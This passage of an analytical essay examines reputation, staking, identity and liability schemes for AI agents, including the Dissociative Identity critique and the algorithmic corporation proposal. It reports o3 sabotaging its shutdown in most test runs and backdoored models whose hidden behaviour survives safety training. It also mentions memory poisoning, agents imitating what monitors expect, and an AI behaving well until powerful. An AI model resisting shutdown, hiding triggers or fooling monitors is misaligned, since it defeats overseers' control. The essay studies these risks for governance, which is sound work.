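If p is one half, the required stake rises from 42 percent to 100 percent of the value handled. The operator of agent 5,120 would have to deposit $100 to handle $100, and tying up that money would cost her half her fee. If p is 5 percent or less, no stake is large enough. Better detection would therefore help honest newcomers as well as clients.

An entry fee with the same effect as the $42 stake would have to add $40 to the existing $10 cost of starting again. Unlike the stake, the $40 would not be refunded. Earning a 10 percent fee on each job, she would need to handle $400 of business to make it back, so anyone who wanted to try the market for a few small jobs would stay away. The entry fee would also be the same whether an operator planned to handle $20 or $100 of business.

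*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much clients can lose to agents they have little reason to trust. Participants extend trust to each other in fixed amounts. A client can pay an agent only if the chains of trust leading from the client to the agent have enough unused capacity to cover the payment. The payment reserves that capacity until the client reports on the work. A good report releases the reserved capacity and adds new trust from that client equal to the payment, while a bad report permanently removes the reserved capacity.

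If honest participants extend trust to a group of fake identities through two links worth $10 each, the group can hold at most $20 of honest clients' money at once, however many identities it creates. In tests, Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities and the limit did not change. Under two simpler policies, which allowed larger payments to agents with more good ratings or more reported business, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold.

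A newcomer to AgentValve pays a nonrefundable fee for her first trust. If she pays $20, a trusted founding member extends $20 of trust to her. A cheat who pays the fee can take no more than she paid. An honest newcomer who makes $2 on each $20 job earns back the fee after ten jobs, and each good report lets her take on more work.

She may still struggle to find clients who can pay her. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments between participants. In 44 cases, the network lacked enough trust for the payment by any route, and only 50 payments succeeded even under the loosest limits they tested. In simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments succeeded. Approving a typical payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is a lot for a one-dollar job. In Friedman and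 Resnick's analysis, such slow starts are less efficient than dues, because dues pass from the newcomer to someone else, while refused business benefits nobody.

AgentValve limits how much clients can lose at any one moment but not over time. If a client doesn't notice a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system releases the trust and the agent can cheat again. The limit also rises as an agent completes well-reviewed jobs. An agent with $1,000 of these jobs may be able to hold another $1,000 of clients' money at once, which brings back the temptation in Gatta and colleagues' model.

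Verifying operators makes it harder for an agent to discard its name and take a new one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) says that tests of whether an account belongs to a unique person don't carry over to agents, which have no body and can be copied easily. It suggests defining a unique agent by its model's fingerprint, a statement from its operator, or a stake. A fingerprint would not separate one operator from another, since thousands of them may run the same weights. It makes more sense to verify the operator and limit how many agents each one can register.

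*Clear Human Web* (2026) shows that this need not expose the operator's name. In its design, a person vouches for a limited number of programs, and a website learns only that someone has vouched for each one. It also describes an earlier system, SyRA, that turns an existing identity into one pseudonym per setting, much like a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A company can't set up such a scheme by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that once agents deal with strangers on open networks, the controls depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure.

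Verification could cost an honest newcomer very little money, but she needs documents the intermediary accepts and has to trust the intermediary with them. She also can't start again under a new name after an honest mistake. How much that matters depends on how long clients hold the mistake against her. In Friedman and Resnick's game with permanent names, one round of punishment is enough to keep everyone honest.

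## The argument that reputation cannot work for language-model agents

In Friedman and Resnick's game, one round of punishment works because a player who has lost points wants to avoid losing more. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that a language-model agent lacks this motive. They conclude that reputation could not govern agents even if every agent had to keep its name, and that people should constrain and monitor agents instead of rating them.

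### Reputation as a feedback loop

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. People and platforms judge what an agent does and reward or punish it. Their judgments form its reputation, which affects how credible it seems to the next client. A client who finds it credible may trust it with a task, and its conduct in that task starts the loop again. On Uber, for instance, customers can learn about a driver from past ratings, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the platform. The loop therefore has both an information function and an incentive function, and Hu and colleagues consider the incentive function more important.

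The paper draws on biology, game theory, economics and computer science to list eight preconditions for the reputation loop to work. It argues that four features of language-model agents break all eight.

| Precondition | What it requires | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party is still the same one later | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Behavioral continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
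| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The rated party and the community both remember what happened | Detachable memory, easy copying |
| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports of it | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts enough to change conduct | Detachable memory, easy copying |
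| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, easy copying |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to a cheat and learn from it | Detachable memory, easy copying |

Hu and colleagues say that humans mostly meet these preconditions because each has one body that lasts, suffers and cannot be copied. They cite brain-imaging research in which social exclusion activated a region also involved in physical pain. Companies have reputations without having bodies, but Hu and colleagues answer that the people behind a company can lose their money, jobs or freedom. This answer weakens their argument considerably, because most agents also have a person or company behind them.

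### When helping a stranger pays

The observability precondition comes from evolutionary biology. People often help strangers who will never be able to repay them, and they can still gain from it if others hear about it and become more willing to help them in turn. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that it can sustain cooperation only if

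q > c/b,

where c is what helping costs the helper, b is what the help is worth to the recipient, and q is the probability that a potential helper knows the recipient's reputation.

The condition follows from a simple case in which everyone refuses to help a person they know to have refused somebody else. Refusing saves c today. The next time the refuser needs help, the potential helper knows about the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds help worth b. The expected loss is qb, so helping is worthwhile only if qb is greater than c. For a favor worth $10 to the recipient, q must be above 0.2 if the favor costs the helper $2, and above 0.6 if it costs $6.

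The condition is harder to meet when refusers can easily change names. Suppose q is 0.9, but four out of five refusers return under a new name that people treat as being in good standing. The chance that a refusal counts against the refuser is then only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and even the $2 favor is no longer worthwhile.

Nowak and Sigmund's rule based a person's reputation only on whether they had helped. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists found this rule cannot keep cooperation stable once people make mistakes. One problem is that anyone who refuses to help a cheat gets the same bad mark as the cheat. Better rules excuse such refusals. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out when rules like these are stable.

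Suppose everyone sees the same ratings, but each new rating is wrong with probability μ. Helping a person in good standing then raises the helper's chance of a good rating from μ to 1 − μ. Under the simplest of these rules a good rating is worth b, so helping is worthwhile if

(1 − 2μ)b > c.

For the $2 favor, this holds as long as fewer than 40 percent of ratings are wrong, so reputation can support cooperation even when records match conduct fairly loosely. But the formula covers only random errors, and an operator who swaps models or buys ratings produces errors on purpose.

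### Four features of agents

Ratings attach to an agent's name, but its operator can replace any part of the agent, from its weights to its tools, while keeping that name. Hu and colleagues compare such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks can all be replaced between voyages.

The agent's persona is also easy to change. A model plays a character described by its training and instructions, so changing the instructions changes the character. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times as fast. An agent can therefore behave differently from the one that earned the rating even if its operator did not intend a change.

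A language-model agent's memory is detachable, because whatever it learns from a task stays in its temporary context or in files that others can edit. Hu and colleagues imagine writing into an agent's context that it has been to jail for misconduct. The agent may express remorse and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson when the context resets. Attackers can also write to stored memory, and in one experiment they cite, attackers used ordinary queries to plant false memories and succeeded 98.2 percent of the time.

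Finally, agents are very easy to copy. An operator can replace a punished instance with an identical one in seconds. Someone else can query a well-rated agent many times, train an imitation on its answers, and run a modified version under another name. Hu and colleagues call this "fork laundering", because clients who recognize the behavior may trust the copy as they trusted the original.

Agents can also build a reputation much faster than people. A thousand instances doing three one-dollar jobs each could honestly earn 3,000 good ratings in an afternoon, and their operator could then cheat on one job worth $10,000. Hu and colleagues expect ratings to do harm in such a market. Clients would trust highly rated agents with riskier work, operators could point to the ratings when something went wrong, and regulators might think the problem was solved.

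The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, and note that courts have never settled which of the states, if any, to hold responsible. They anticipate the objection that this trivializes the suffering of people with the disorder, and answer that they are comparing governance problems, not experiences. The comparison still suggests that people with the disorder are bad credit risks, and the argument would lose little without it.

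### Reputation among model agents

If agents could not respond to reputation, giving them one should not change how they behave. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested this with groups of 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. They made some agents public-spirited and others self-interested. With their system, RepuNet, each agent wrote a short description of its partner after every encounter and scored the partner from −1 to 1. It also updated a similar description of itself, decided whether to keep the partner as a contact, and could gossip about the partner to others.

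The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the second game, agents chose whether to join an energy-saving program that helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, one agent invested money with another, who could share the proceeds as agreed or break the agreement. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

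| Version of the system | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the gain came from the reputations. Gossip added only a few points, perhaps because about 90 percent of it in the energy-saving game was positive, so agents seldom used it to warn each other about defectors.

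Hu and colleagues accept these results, but reply that RepuNet works because its agents kept their identities and configurations and nobody attacked the system. This is a fair description of the experiment, and ERC-8004 guarantees none of those conditions. Still, the agents had no bodies and their weights never changed, so the experiment counts against the claim that a party must suffer from a bad reputation to respond to one. Why they responded is less clear, because RepuNet kept prompting them to consider their own reputations, which might encourage cooperation even in an agent that expected no consequences.

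A later experiment separated these explanations better by varying the future the agents faced. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a donation game like Nowak and Sigmund's, in which the same two agents never met twice. They told the agents to maximize their own long-term gains. In some runs, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

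When the game had no set end, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never cooperated without gossip. With gossip, they cooperated 69 to 100 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always cooperated. The four ordinary chat models cooperated 0 to 36 percent of the time without gossip and 60 to 99 percent with it.

When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to cooperate even with gossip, as game theory predicts. Nobody can punish a refusal after the last round, so everyone refuses in that round. Because they will refuse then anyway, the threat of refusing can't deter anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The reasoning models also cooperated less when Zhu and colleagues made future gains count for less.

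An instance that ends with its task is in a game with a known last round, so these results seem to support Hu and colleagues. But judging by the reported scores, each agent made only four decisions as a donor in a run, even in the game with no set end. The models had no long history to draw on, so they were apparently responding to the description of the game as endless. An instance may therefore take its reputation into account if it is told that it has a future, whether or not it does.

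An operator who wants a careful agent can use this, but one who wants to cheat can delete the sentence. In these experiments, sensitivity to sanctions depended largely on the configuration, which clients usually can't see, so a client still needs a reason to believe that the operator wants the agent to behave well.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the system against misuse by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism. Most models still earned more than those two because they checked the gossip against their own experience. But cooperation fell sharply when agents could send only ones and zeros with no agreed meaning instead of written messages. Ratings on ERC-8004 have a similar weakness because they are labeled inconsistently.

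### What a model takes itself to be

Someone who writes an agent's instructions can also tell the model what it is. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues studied this in *The Artificial Self* (2026). A model can regard itself as one running instance, the weights, a persona, or the whole system around them. According to Hu and colleagues, changing what a model regarded as itself in these experiments altered its behavior as much as changing its goals did. Models' descriptions of themselves also shifted towards what the interviewer expected.

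Hu and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed self for a reputation to describe. Douglas and colleagues are more hopeful, and want to help AI systems develop "coherent and cooperative self-models". This could affect incentives, because a model that identifies with its weights might care whether the developer withdraws the version, whereas one that identifies with the instance has nothing to lose when the task ends.

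The experiments Hu and colleagues report do not establish that a model would protect its version's record in this way. If it did, it might do so by hiding mistakes, as an employee who fears dismissal might. An instance with nothing to lose at least doesn't have that reason to lie about what it did.

### Punishing an instance

Hu and colleagues are most convincing about punishment. They argue that punishing an agent achieves none of four purposes that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified for it. Deterrence fails because an instance carries no fear of punishment from one session to the next. Retribution fails because it requires someone who can suffer. Locking an offender away protects nobody if the operator can restart the same configuration in seconds, and rehabilitation fails because experience does not change the weights.

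This seems right for the instance that ordered 400 boxes. The company can stop it as a precaution, but the instance won't learn from being stopped. The argument is weaker for a model version, which a developer can retrain or withdraw everywhere at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues call retraining a technical process rather than moral growth, but a company that only wants its orders to be right doesn't need the model to grow morally.

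They also cite a survey of 3,559 people as evidence that the public wants to punish AI while recognizing that it would do no good. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 US residents and then repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read about one harmful act in medicine or war by a supervised or fully autonomous AI program, robot or human.

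On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the AI programs and robots and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they had done at only 0.54. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or serve as retribution (−0.89), but leaned towards thinking it could reform the machine (0.55), a finding that Hu and colleagues leave out.

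The participants may have been partly right about reform, since developers can retrain a version. The survey measured opinions before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about what sanctions do to an agent, though better evidence about what the public will accept. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines wanted more of it, but most wanted to punish the machine whatever they thought it would achieve. A company could exploit this desire by publicly retiring an agent after a scandal while leaving the people who set it up in place.

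### Agents built to persist

One reply to Hu and colleagues is that developers can build persistent agents. *Synergy* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps notes, skills, plans and contacts between sessions so that others can come to know it and rely on its record. The agent also scores its past work and retrieves successful examples for similar tasks. The consequences of its work can then affect its later behavior even though its weights stay the same.

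Hu and colleagues would call such a memory somebody else's database, since the operator can wipe or rewrite it without the agent noticing. But a company's managers can also edit its files, and the company can still have a reputation. It matters more whether whoever controls the memory bears the consequences of what the agent does with it. Nie and colleagues also want some of an agent's experience to be transferable to new agents. This is useful, but it lets a new agent start with skills whose record belongs to another agent.

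*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) goes further and treats the model itself as replaceable. It defines an agent as an identity record, a private memory, and a versioned body of code, instructions and tools. To move the agent to a new model or computer, the operator stops the old copy and bars it from acting, saves and checks its state, connects that state to the new model or computer, and resumes the unfinished work. Identity, memory and body must carry over intact, and only one copy may have authority to act. The operator must also be able to see any change in what the agent can do, and a label such as the new model's name must not overwrite the agent's own.

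In one test, an agent kept its identity, memory and task history when it moved from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude. In another, tasks moved from Codex to a system called Muse and back five times, each time on the first attempt. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaves the same after a move. They also assume that copies cooperate, so the rule against two copies acting at once can't by itself stop a stolen copy with its own working credentials.

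This kind of persistence helps with accountability more than with prediction. A supplier with a half-finished order would know which agent had taken it over and who had authorized the change. But a rating the agent earned while running on Codex is weak evidence about how it will behave on Claude. By design, the agent keeps its name and memory while its weights change, as MJ Rathbun did. Hu and colleagues expect ratings to mislead in this situation.

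Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, built a benchmark called PAI-Bench to study whether an agent's identity affects what it does. They wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, an ancestor, a mission and values, and installed each one in three versions of GPT-5.6. They then put 32 questions or scenarios to each of the 48 resulting agents.

Every agent correctly named its ancestor when asked directly which identity came before it. When the 48 agents were asked for four sentences about who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator, only 1 named its ancestor, 14 gave their own name, and 39 gave the label of the software they were running in. In a follow-up with eight identities, the number of agents that included all three key names rose from none to seven when the request listed the details wanted.

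The result means that a client can't confirm an agent's identity just by checking that its memory contains the right facts. An agent that leaves its ancestor out of a self-description has done nothing wrong, though, and the question did not ask for the name outright. A client would care more about whether the agent acts on its stated values. PAI-Bench includes scenarios that test this, but its overall scores depend partly on which model grades the answers. Claude Opus 5 scored one set of answers 12.5 percentage points lower on average than GPT-6 Astra did. The benchmark also has not yet tested the same agent before and after a change of model, which would matter most to a client of a migrating agent.

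Persistence also gives mistakes more time to do damage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on controlling, correcting or deleting it. The rarest capability was undoing the effects of a bad record. A false note about a supplier can affect orders months later, after other notes have been based on it. To reform such an agent, its operator must be able to find the note and everything based on it. No manager can do that with a clerk's memory, so persistent agents could eventually be easier to correct than people.

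### Prediction without deterrence

The case of GPT-4o showed that a version's pooled record can help predict how its next instance will behave, even though the record never deterred any instance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a record can be a guide to regularities, but say that updates, changing personas and detachable memory make it less reliable. They then call reputation "meaningless" for agents whose behavior changes, which does not follow. A less reliable forecast can still be better than none, and a client can ask how long ago the configuration last changed.

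Two of their supporting arguments do not show that a record of an agent's work would be useless. They point out that about 95 percent of listings on one rental platform have near-top ratings, and reason that if ratings work this badly for people, they must be useless for agents. But the inflation comes from how people rate, and a count of failed purchase orders need not be inflated in the same way. They also cite a proof that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a prompt exists that will trigger that behavior. But a purchasing company wants to know how often such prompts turn up in its own work, and a record of similar work can help it estimate that unless an attacker is choosing the prompts.

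Deception is a more serious problem for the information function. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and later safety training didn't remove the hidden bad behavior. Three thousand clean tasks wouldn't expose that behavior if none contained the trigger. A good record therefore can't justify giving an agent unlimited access to a bank account, although it may justify letting the agent order parts.

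### Constraint in advance

Hu and colleagues want to replace ratings with "behavioral harnesses," which have three parts. The first, configuration binding, cryptographically ties an agent's identity to its weights, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the record. The second compares the agent's behavior with what its operator declared it would do. The third automatically restricts, isolates or stops the agent if the two differ.

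In the purchasing example, a limit on the value or quantity of an order would have held the 400 boxes until somebody confirmed them. A ban on posting about named people without approval would have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack. Neither rule requires the agent to remember or fear anything, which is the main advantage of the approach. But someone has to impose the rule, and MJ Rathbun's operator had chosen to leave the agent alone. A platform such as GitHub could have imposed such a rule on its own site, but not on the agent's blog.

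Hu and colleagues concede that they have not worked out a full design. Configuration binding requires somebody to decide how small a change should count. Agents may learn to imitate the behavior a monitor expects, which would lead to an arms race. Insurance for agents would need statistics that do not exist yet, and nobody knows how these mechanisms would work together. Hu and colleagues also accept that constraints may limit useful innovation, which they consider unavoidable.

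The granularity problem may be the hardest of these. Suppose the purchasing agent saves a useful note about a supplier after every 100 orders. If each note resets the record, the company never has more than 100 orders to judge by. Even if all 100 were right, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent after 3,000 correct orders. If notes do not reset the record, the agent keeps its good record even after an attacker plants a false note. Hu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that an identity that reflected every change in real time is not realistically achievable.

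A reset also assumes there is a record worth resetting. Configuration binding would keep reputation but attach it to something more informative than a name, which is probably the most useful idea in the paper. Binding may cost a lot, since Anthropic's prototype for proving which weights produced a reply was already expensive to run and covered only the weights.

Monitoring raises a privacy problem that Hu and colleagues dismiss too quickly. They argue that agents have no privacy interests and that a monitor checks the agent's compliance, not the content of the human interactions it handles. But a monitor often can't tell whether an agent is following its instructions without reading those instructions, which can be as private as the ones in Flanagan's flight-booking example.

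Constraints also do not help a client choose between agents. Two agents may stay within every limit while one finds good suppliers and the other finds poor ones, and the client can tell them apart only from experience of their work. The client must also decide which company's harness to rely on, and that will depend partly on how well the company's earlier harnesses have worked. Rules set in advance protect better than ratings against rare and serious harm, but clients will still need ratings, or something like them, to judge quality.

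### When nobody is behind the agent

If an instance cannot be deterred, the obvious alternative is to hold its operator responsible. Hu and colleagues agree that this works for today's commercial services, whose operators are identifiable. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the top will understand and control less of what happens. That person may end up in what Elish called a moral crumple zone, blamed for outcomes they had little control over. The approach fails completely when an agent has no operator, for instance because another agent created it or its owner abandoned it while it was still running.

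They say that the internet is moving in this direction and point to experimental agents on blockchains that control their own funds and create successors. Those agents show that the situation is possible, but not that it will become common. MJ Rathbun, an agent whose human operator nobody could find, illustrates a problem that already exists and does not fit their scheme.

The right remedy depends on whether an agent has a hidden operator or none at all. Identity checks and deposits would help with a hidden operator, who can still fear exposure. If there is no operator, others may only be able to stop the agent or cut off its funds. The algorithmic corporation, a proposed legal entity that AI systems would run and humans would own, is meant to ensure that someone can always be made to pay.

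## The algorithmic corporation: a legal entity that outlasts its agents

A law firm can keep its clients' trust long after its founding partners have died. The algorithmic corporation is a proposal to give AI agents a similar legal entity, one that keeps its name, property and debts while the agents that run it come and go. It builds on an older idea in economics, that a firm can have a reputation its members lack.

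### Why a short-lived owner protects a name

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps asked why clients would trust a seller who expects to do one deal and leave. They might if the seller owns a firm's name and can sell it afterwards. Clients deal with the firm only as long as nobody has cheated under its name, so a seller who cheats keeps the gain but can no longer sell the name.

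The earlier example of honest work and cheating shows how strong this motive can be. Honest work earns 10 per task, cheating earns 50 once, and d is the chance of a further task. Suppose each owner does one task and then sells the name, and that buyers compete until its price P equals what it is worth to them:

P = 10 + dP, so P = 10/(1 − d).

If d is 0.9, the name sells for 100. An honest owner earns 10 and has a 90 percent chance of selling the name for 100, for an expected total of 100, while a cheat gets 50. Honesty is the better choice if d is at least 0.8, the same threshold as for a worker who never leaves.

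An AI instance also ends after one task, but it cannot own the firm's name or keep the money from selling it. Kreps's argument therefore applies to the owner of a firm that uses AI agents, and to the agents only if they also lose something when the name loses value.

Steven Tadelis's *What's in a Name?* (1999) models sales of business names that clients cannot see. Some businesses are more able than others, and clients know only the record attached to a name. Tadelis showed that no equilibrium exists in which only able businesses buy good names. If one did, clients would put any failure down to bad luck and keep trusting the name. Less able businesses would then lose nothing by failing, so they would pay as much for a good name as able ones would. Some good names therefore end up with less able businesses, a risk that ERC-8004's transferable registrations also carry.

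### Which AI did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to solve a problem they illustrate with a story set in 2030. A user lets the Claude app speed up a slow home network. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Twenty minutes later, Amazon's Alexa announces that the connection can be 60 percent better and offers to explain the details, but the user declines.

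Three months later, two FBI agents visit. The home network has been connecting through other people's access points, including a defense contractor's, and the FBI agents call this a felony. The user asks Claude to investigate. The open-source agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, but those agents no longer exist. An agent identifying itself as a particular build of Claude had approved the connection, and nobody claims that agent as theirs.

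Inside one company, a detailed trace could answer most of the FBI's questions. But in the story, agents from several companies took part, and their operators may not want investigators to find them. Arbel and colleagues point out that even careful operators prefer agents that are hard to trace, in case something goes wrong. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

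They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks' customer checks tie payments to people. In the matplotlib case, thin identity would have given Shambaugh someone to sue. Thick identity identifies the AI itself as a lasting actor with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalize it directly.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but not enough, because operators cannot foresee or check everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee kills someone, the law may hold Walmart liable for poor supervision, but it also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. An operator who watched an agent closely enough to prevent every harm would lose most of the benefit of having one.

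The law also has to penalize the right actor. Suppose the authorities always punish Anna for what she or her identical twin Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this gives her no reason to behave. If each twin is satisfied whenever either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame and leave Betty free to continue. The law should punish the twins separately in the first case and together in the second. Two copies of a model could be in either situation.

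Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But a few words in the prompt could then change what counts as the actor, as in the experiments of Douglas and colleagues.

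### Owned by humans and run by AIs

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, like an ordinary corporation. Identifiable humans would own it, and a sale would take effect only after public registration, so customers could see changes of ownership that are hidden in Tadelis's model. AIs would make its decisions, which existing law often prevents. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

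Courts usually decide whether a company has acted by asking who did what. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers hire employees. Courts can't trace actions this way if nobody can tell the AIs apart, so an A-corp would act through a digital certificate. The AI manager would hold a secret key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs. In the home-network story, the manager might let one copy of Claude inspect the settings without changing them, and let another spend up to $100. A bank could check the permission against a public registry without knowing which instance had presented it.

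Only acts done with the certificate would count as the A-corp's, and they would all count, even if a subordinate AI had done something its manager never wanted. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognize no separate agent to blame. An A-corp would also be a legal person with duties of its own, which answers O'Keefe's objection that an AI agent has no legal duty to breach.

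The certificate works best for purchases and loans, where the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. It works less well for trespass and accidents. A router with a factory password doesn't check for a corporate certificate, so the connection to the defense contractor might have been made without one. Read literally, the rule would then mean that no A-corp had made the connection. Investigators would have to start from something an A-corp had signed, such as a payment to MeshBoost or a payment for computing power, but an agent running an open model on a home computer might not have made any such payment.

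Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would leave many victims unprotected, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. Some businesses would also prefer not to know whose agent they were serving. The proposal would eventually require AI agents to present credentials for significant public actions and require businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. In ordinary transactions, the customer would see only the A-corp's credential, and investigators could obtain the owner's name later. This would protect owners' privacy, but it is hard to reconcile with the plan to record ownership publicly.

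### From shared resources to a single actor

The ownership record provides thin identity. Thick identity is harder to establish because nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its weights. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody would need to, because A-corps would organize themselves into coherent actors. The table groups the steps of this argument by the kind of support each has.

| Step | Support |
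|---|---|
| AI agents pursue goals and adapt when costs change | Evidence from agents' performance on long tasks and from experiments with incentives |
| They need resources, above all computing power | Argument, close to true by definition |
| The A-corp holds the resources, so a fine obstructs its managers' goals | A legal design that nobody has tested |
| Managers share control only with AIs that share their goals | Argument by analogy with company founders, plus some research on models' knowledge of their own goals |
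| A-corps with conflicting managers run out of money | Argument by analogy with competition between firms |
| The survivors behave as single actors and respond to penalties | Conclusion from the earlier steps |

The first step has the best support. Agents already change their approach when a tool fails or a method becomes too expensive. Arbel and colleagues have built a public simulation in which models adjust their behavior as the expected legal penalty changes. The simulation has the same limitation as Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, because responding to a penalty described in a prompt is different from protecting a company's assets for months.

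The argument about resources is convincing while a task is under way, because an agent with no computing power cannot run, whatever its goal. But the instance that ordered 400 boxes needed its employer's account only that morning, and a fine the following month would not have affected anything it was trying to do. A fine matters more to an AI that manages a warehouse for years, or to a series of instances that share that goal. Thick identity therefore fits long-running agents much better than an instance that ends with its task.

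The managers also don't own the resources. A human owner whose goals differ from theirs could take all the money as dividends and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of its assets on their own goals. This would give the AIs something to lose, but it would require owners to pay for aims they may not share or fully understand.

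To illustrate shared control, Arbel and colleagues describe two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds the key and does not know whether the Copenhagen instance would divert the money. It could start by letting the Copenhagen instance compare prices for a car to the airport, then give it more authority as it becomes more confident in the other's work, much as a manager does with a new employee. Even an AI with different goals could do useful work under narrow permissions, just as a stock clerk can without sharing the founder's vision.

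This works only if the keyholder judges other AIs' goals correctly. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that models have some knowledge of their own internal states, which might help a keyholder predict an exact copy but would not help much with another company's model. Exact copies can also be rivals if each aims to be the one that helps the user. Even copies that cooperate would share the keyholder's blind spots, so the A-corp might pursue one goal coherently and still misread every order form from a particular supplier.

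If a keyholder gives broad authority to a rival, Arbel and colleagues expect both to quickly spend all of the A-corp's money on their own goals. Over time, the better-organized A-corps would survive. But this process removes a bad A-corp only after it fails, and perhaps after it harms someone. An owner could also keep an incoherent A-corp going by adding money. The process favors whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, which could include harming people without getting caught.

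### Objections and replies

Arbel and colleagues say that they use words such as "want" only to describe behavior, and that the law gave rights to corporations without supposing that corporations had feelings. This is a good answer to readers who think the proposal treats AIs as persons with desires and fears, because an AI does not need to fear a fine to avoid one. Whether a given AI does avoid fines is an empirical question, and the answer will probably depend on the model and its instructions.

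A more dangerous possibility is an AI manager that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. An A-corp might give such an AI a legal way to collect money. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that legal authorities can at least see and confiscate what a registered A-corp holds. They also think that a lawful way to gain resources would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend a legal system they profit from.

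The replies are stronger for an AI with modest power than for one that could defeat the authorities, because confiscation works only while a court can enforce its orders. The A-corp's clean record would also give no warning that it would defy them.

If A-corps succeed, AIs could come to control a large part of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They argue that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, exclude them from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they established a record of trustworthiness. But all of these remedies depend on humans keeping political control, and people who fear that A-corps would use their wealth to gain political influence doubt that humans would keep it.

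The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues think that control over access to large markets and computing power could limit such moves.

The design may be weakest in its treatment of owners with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested. They argue that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that penalizing owners for harm they could not have prevented does not deter harm.

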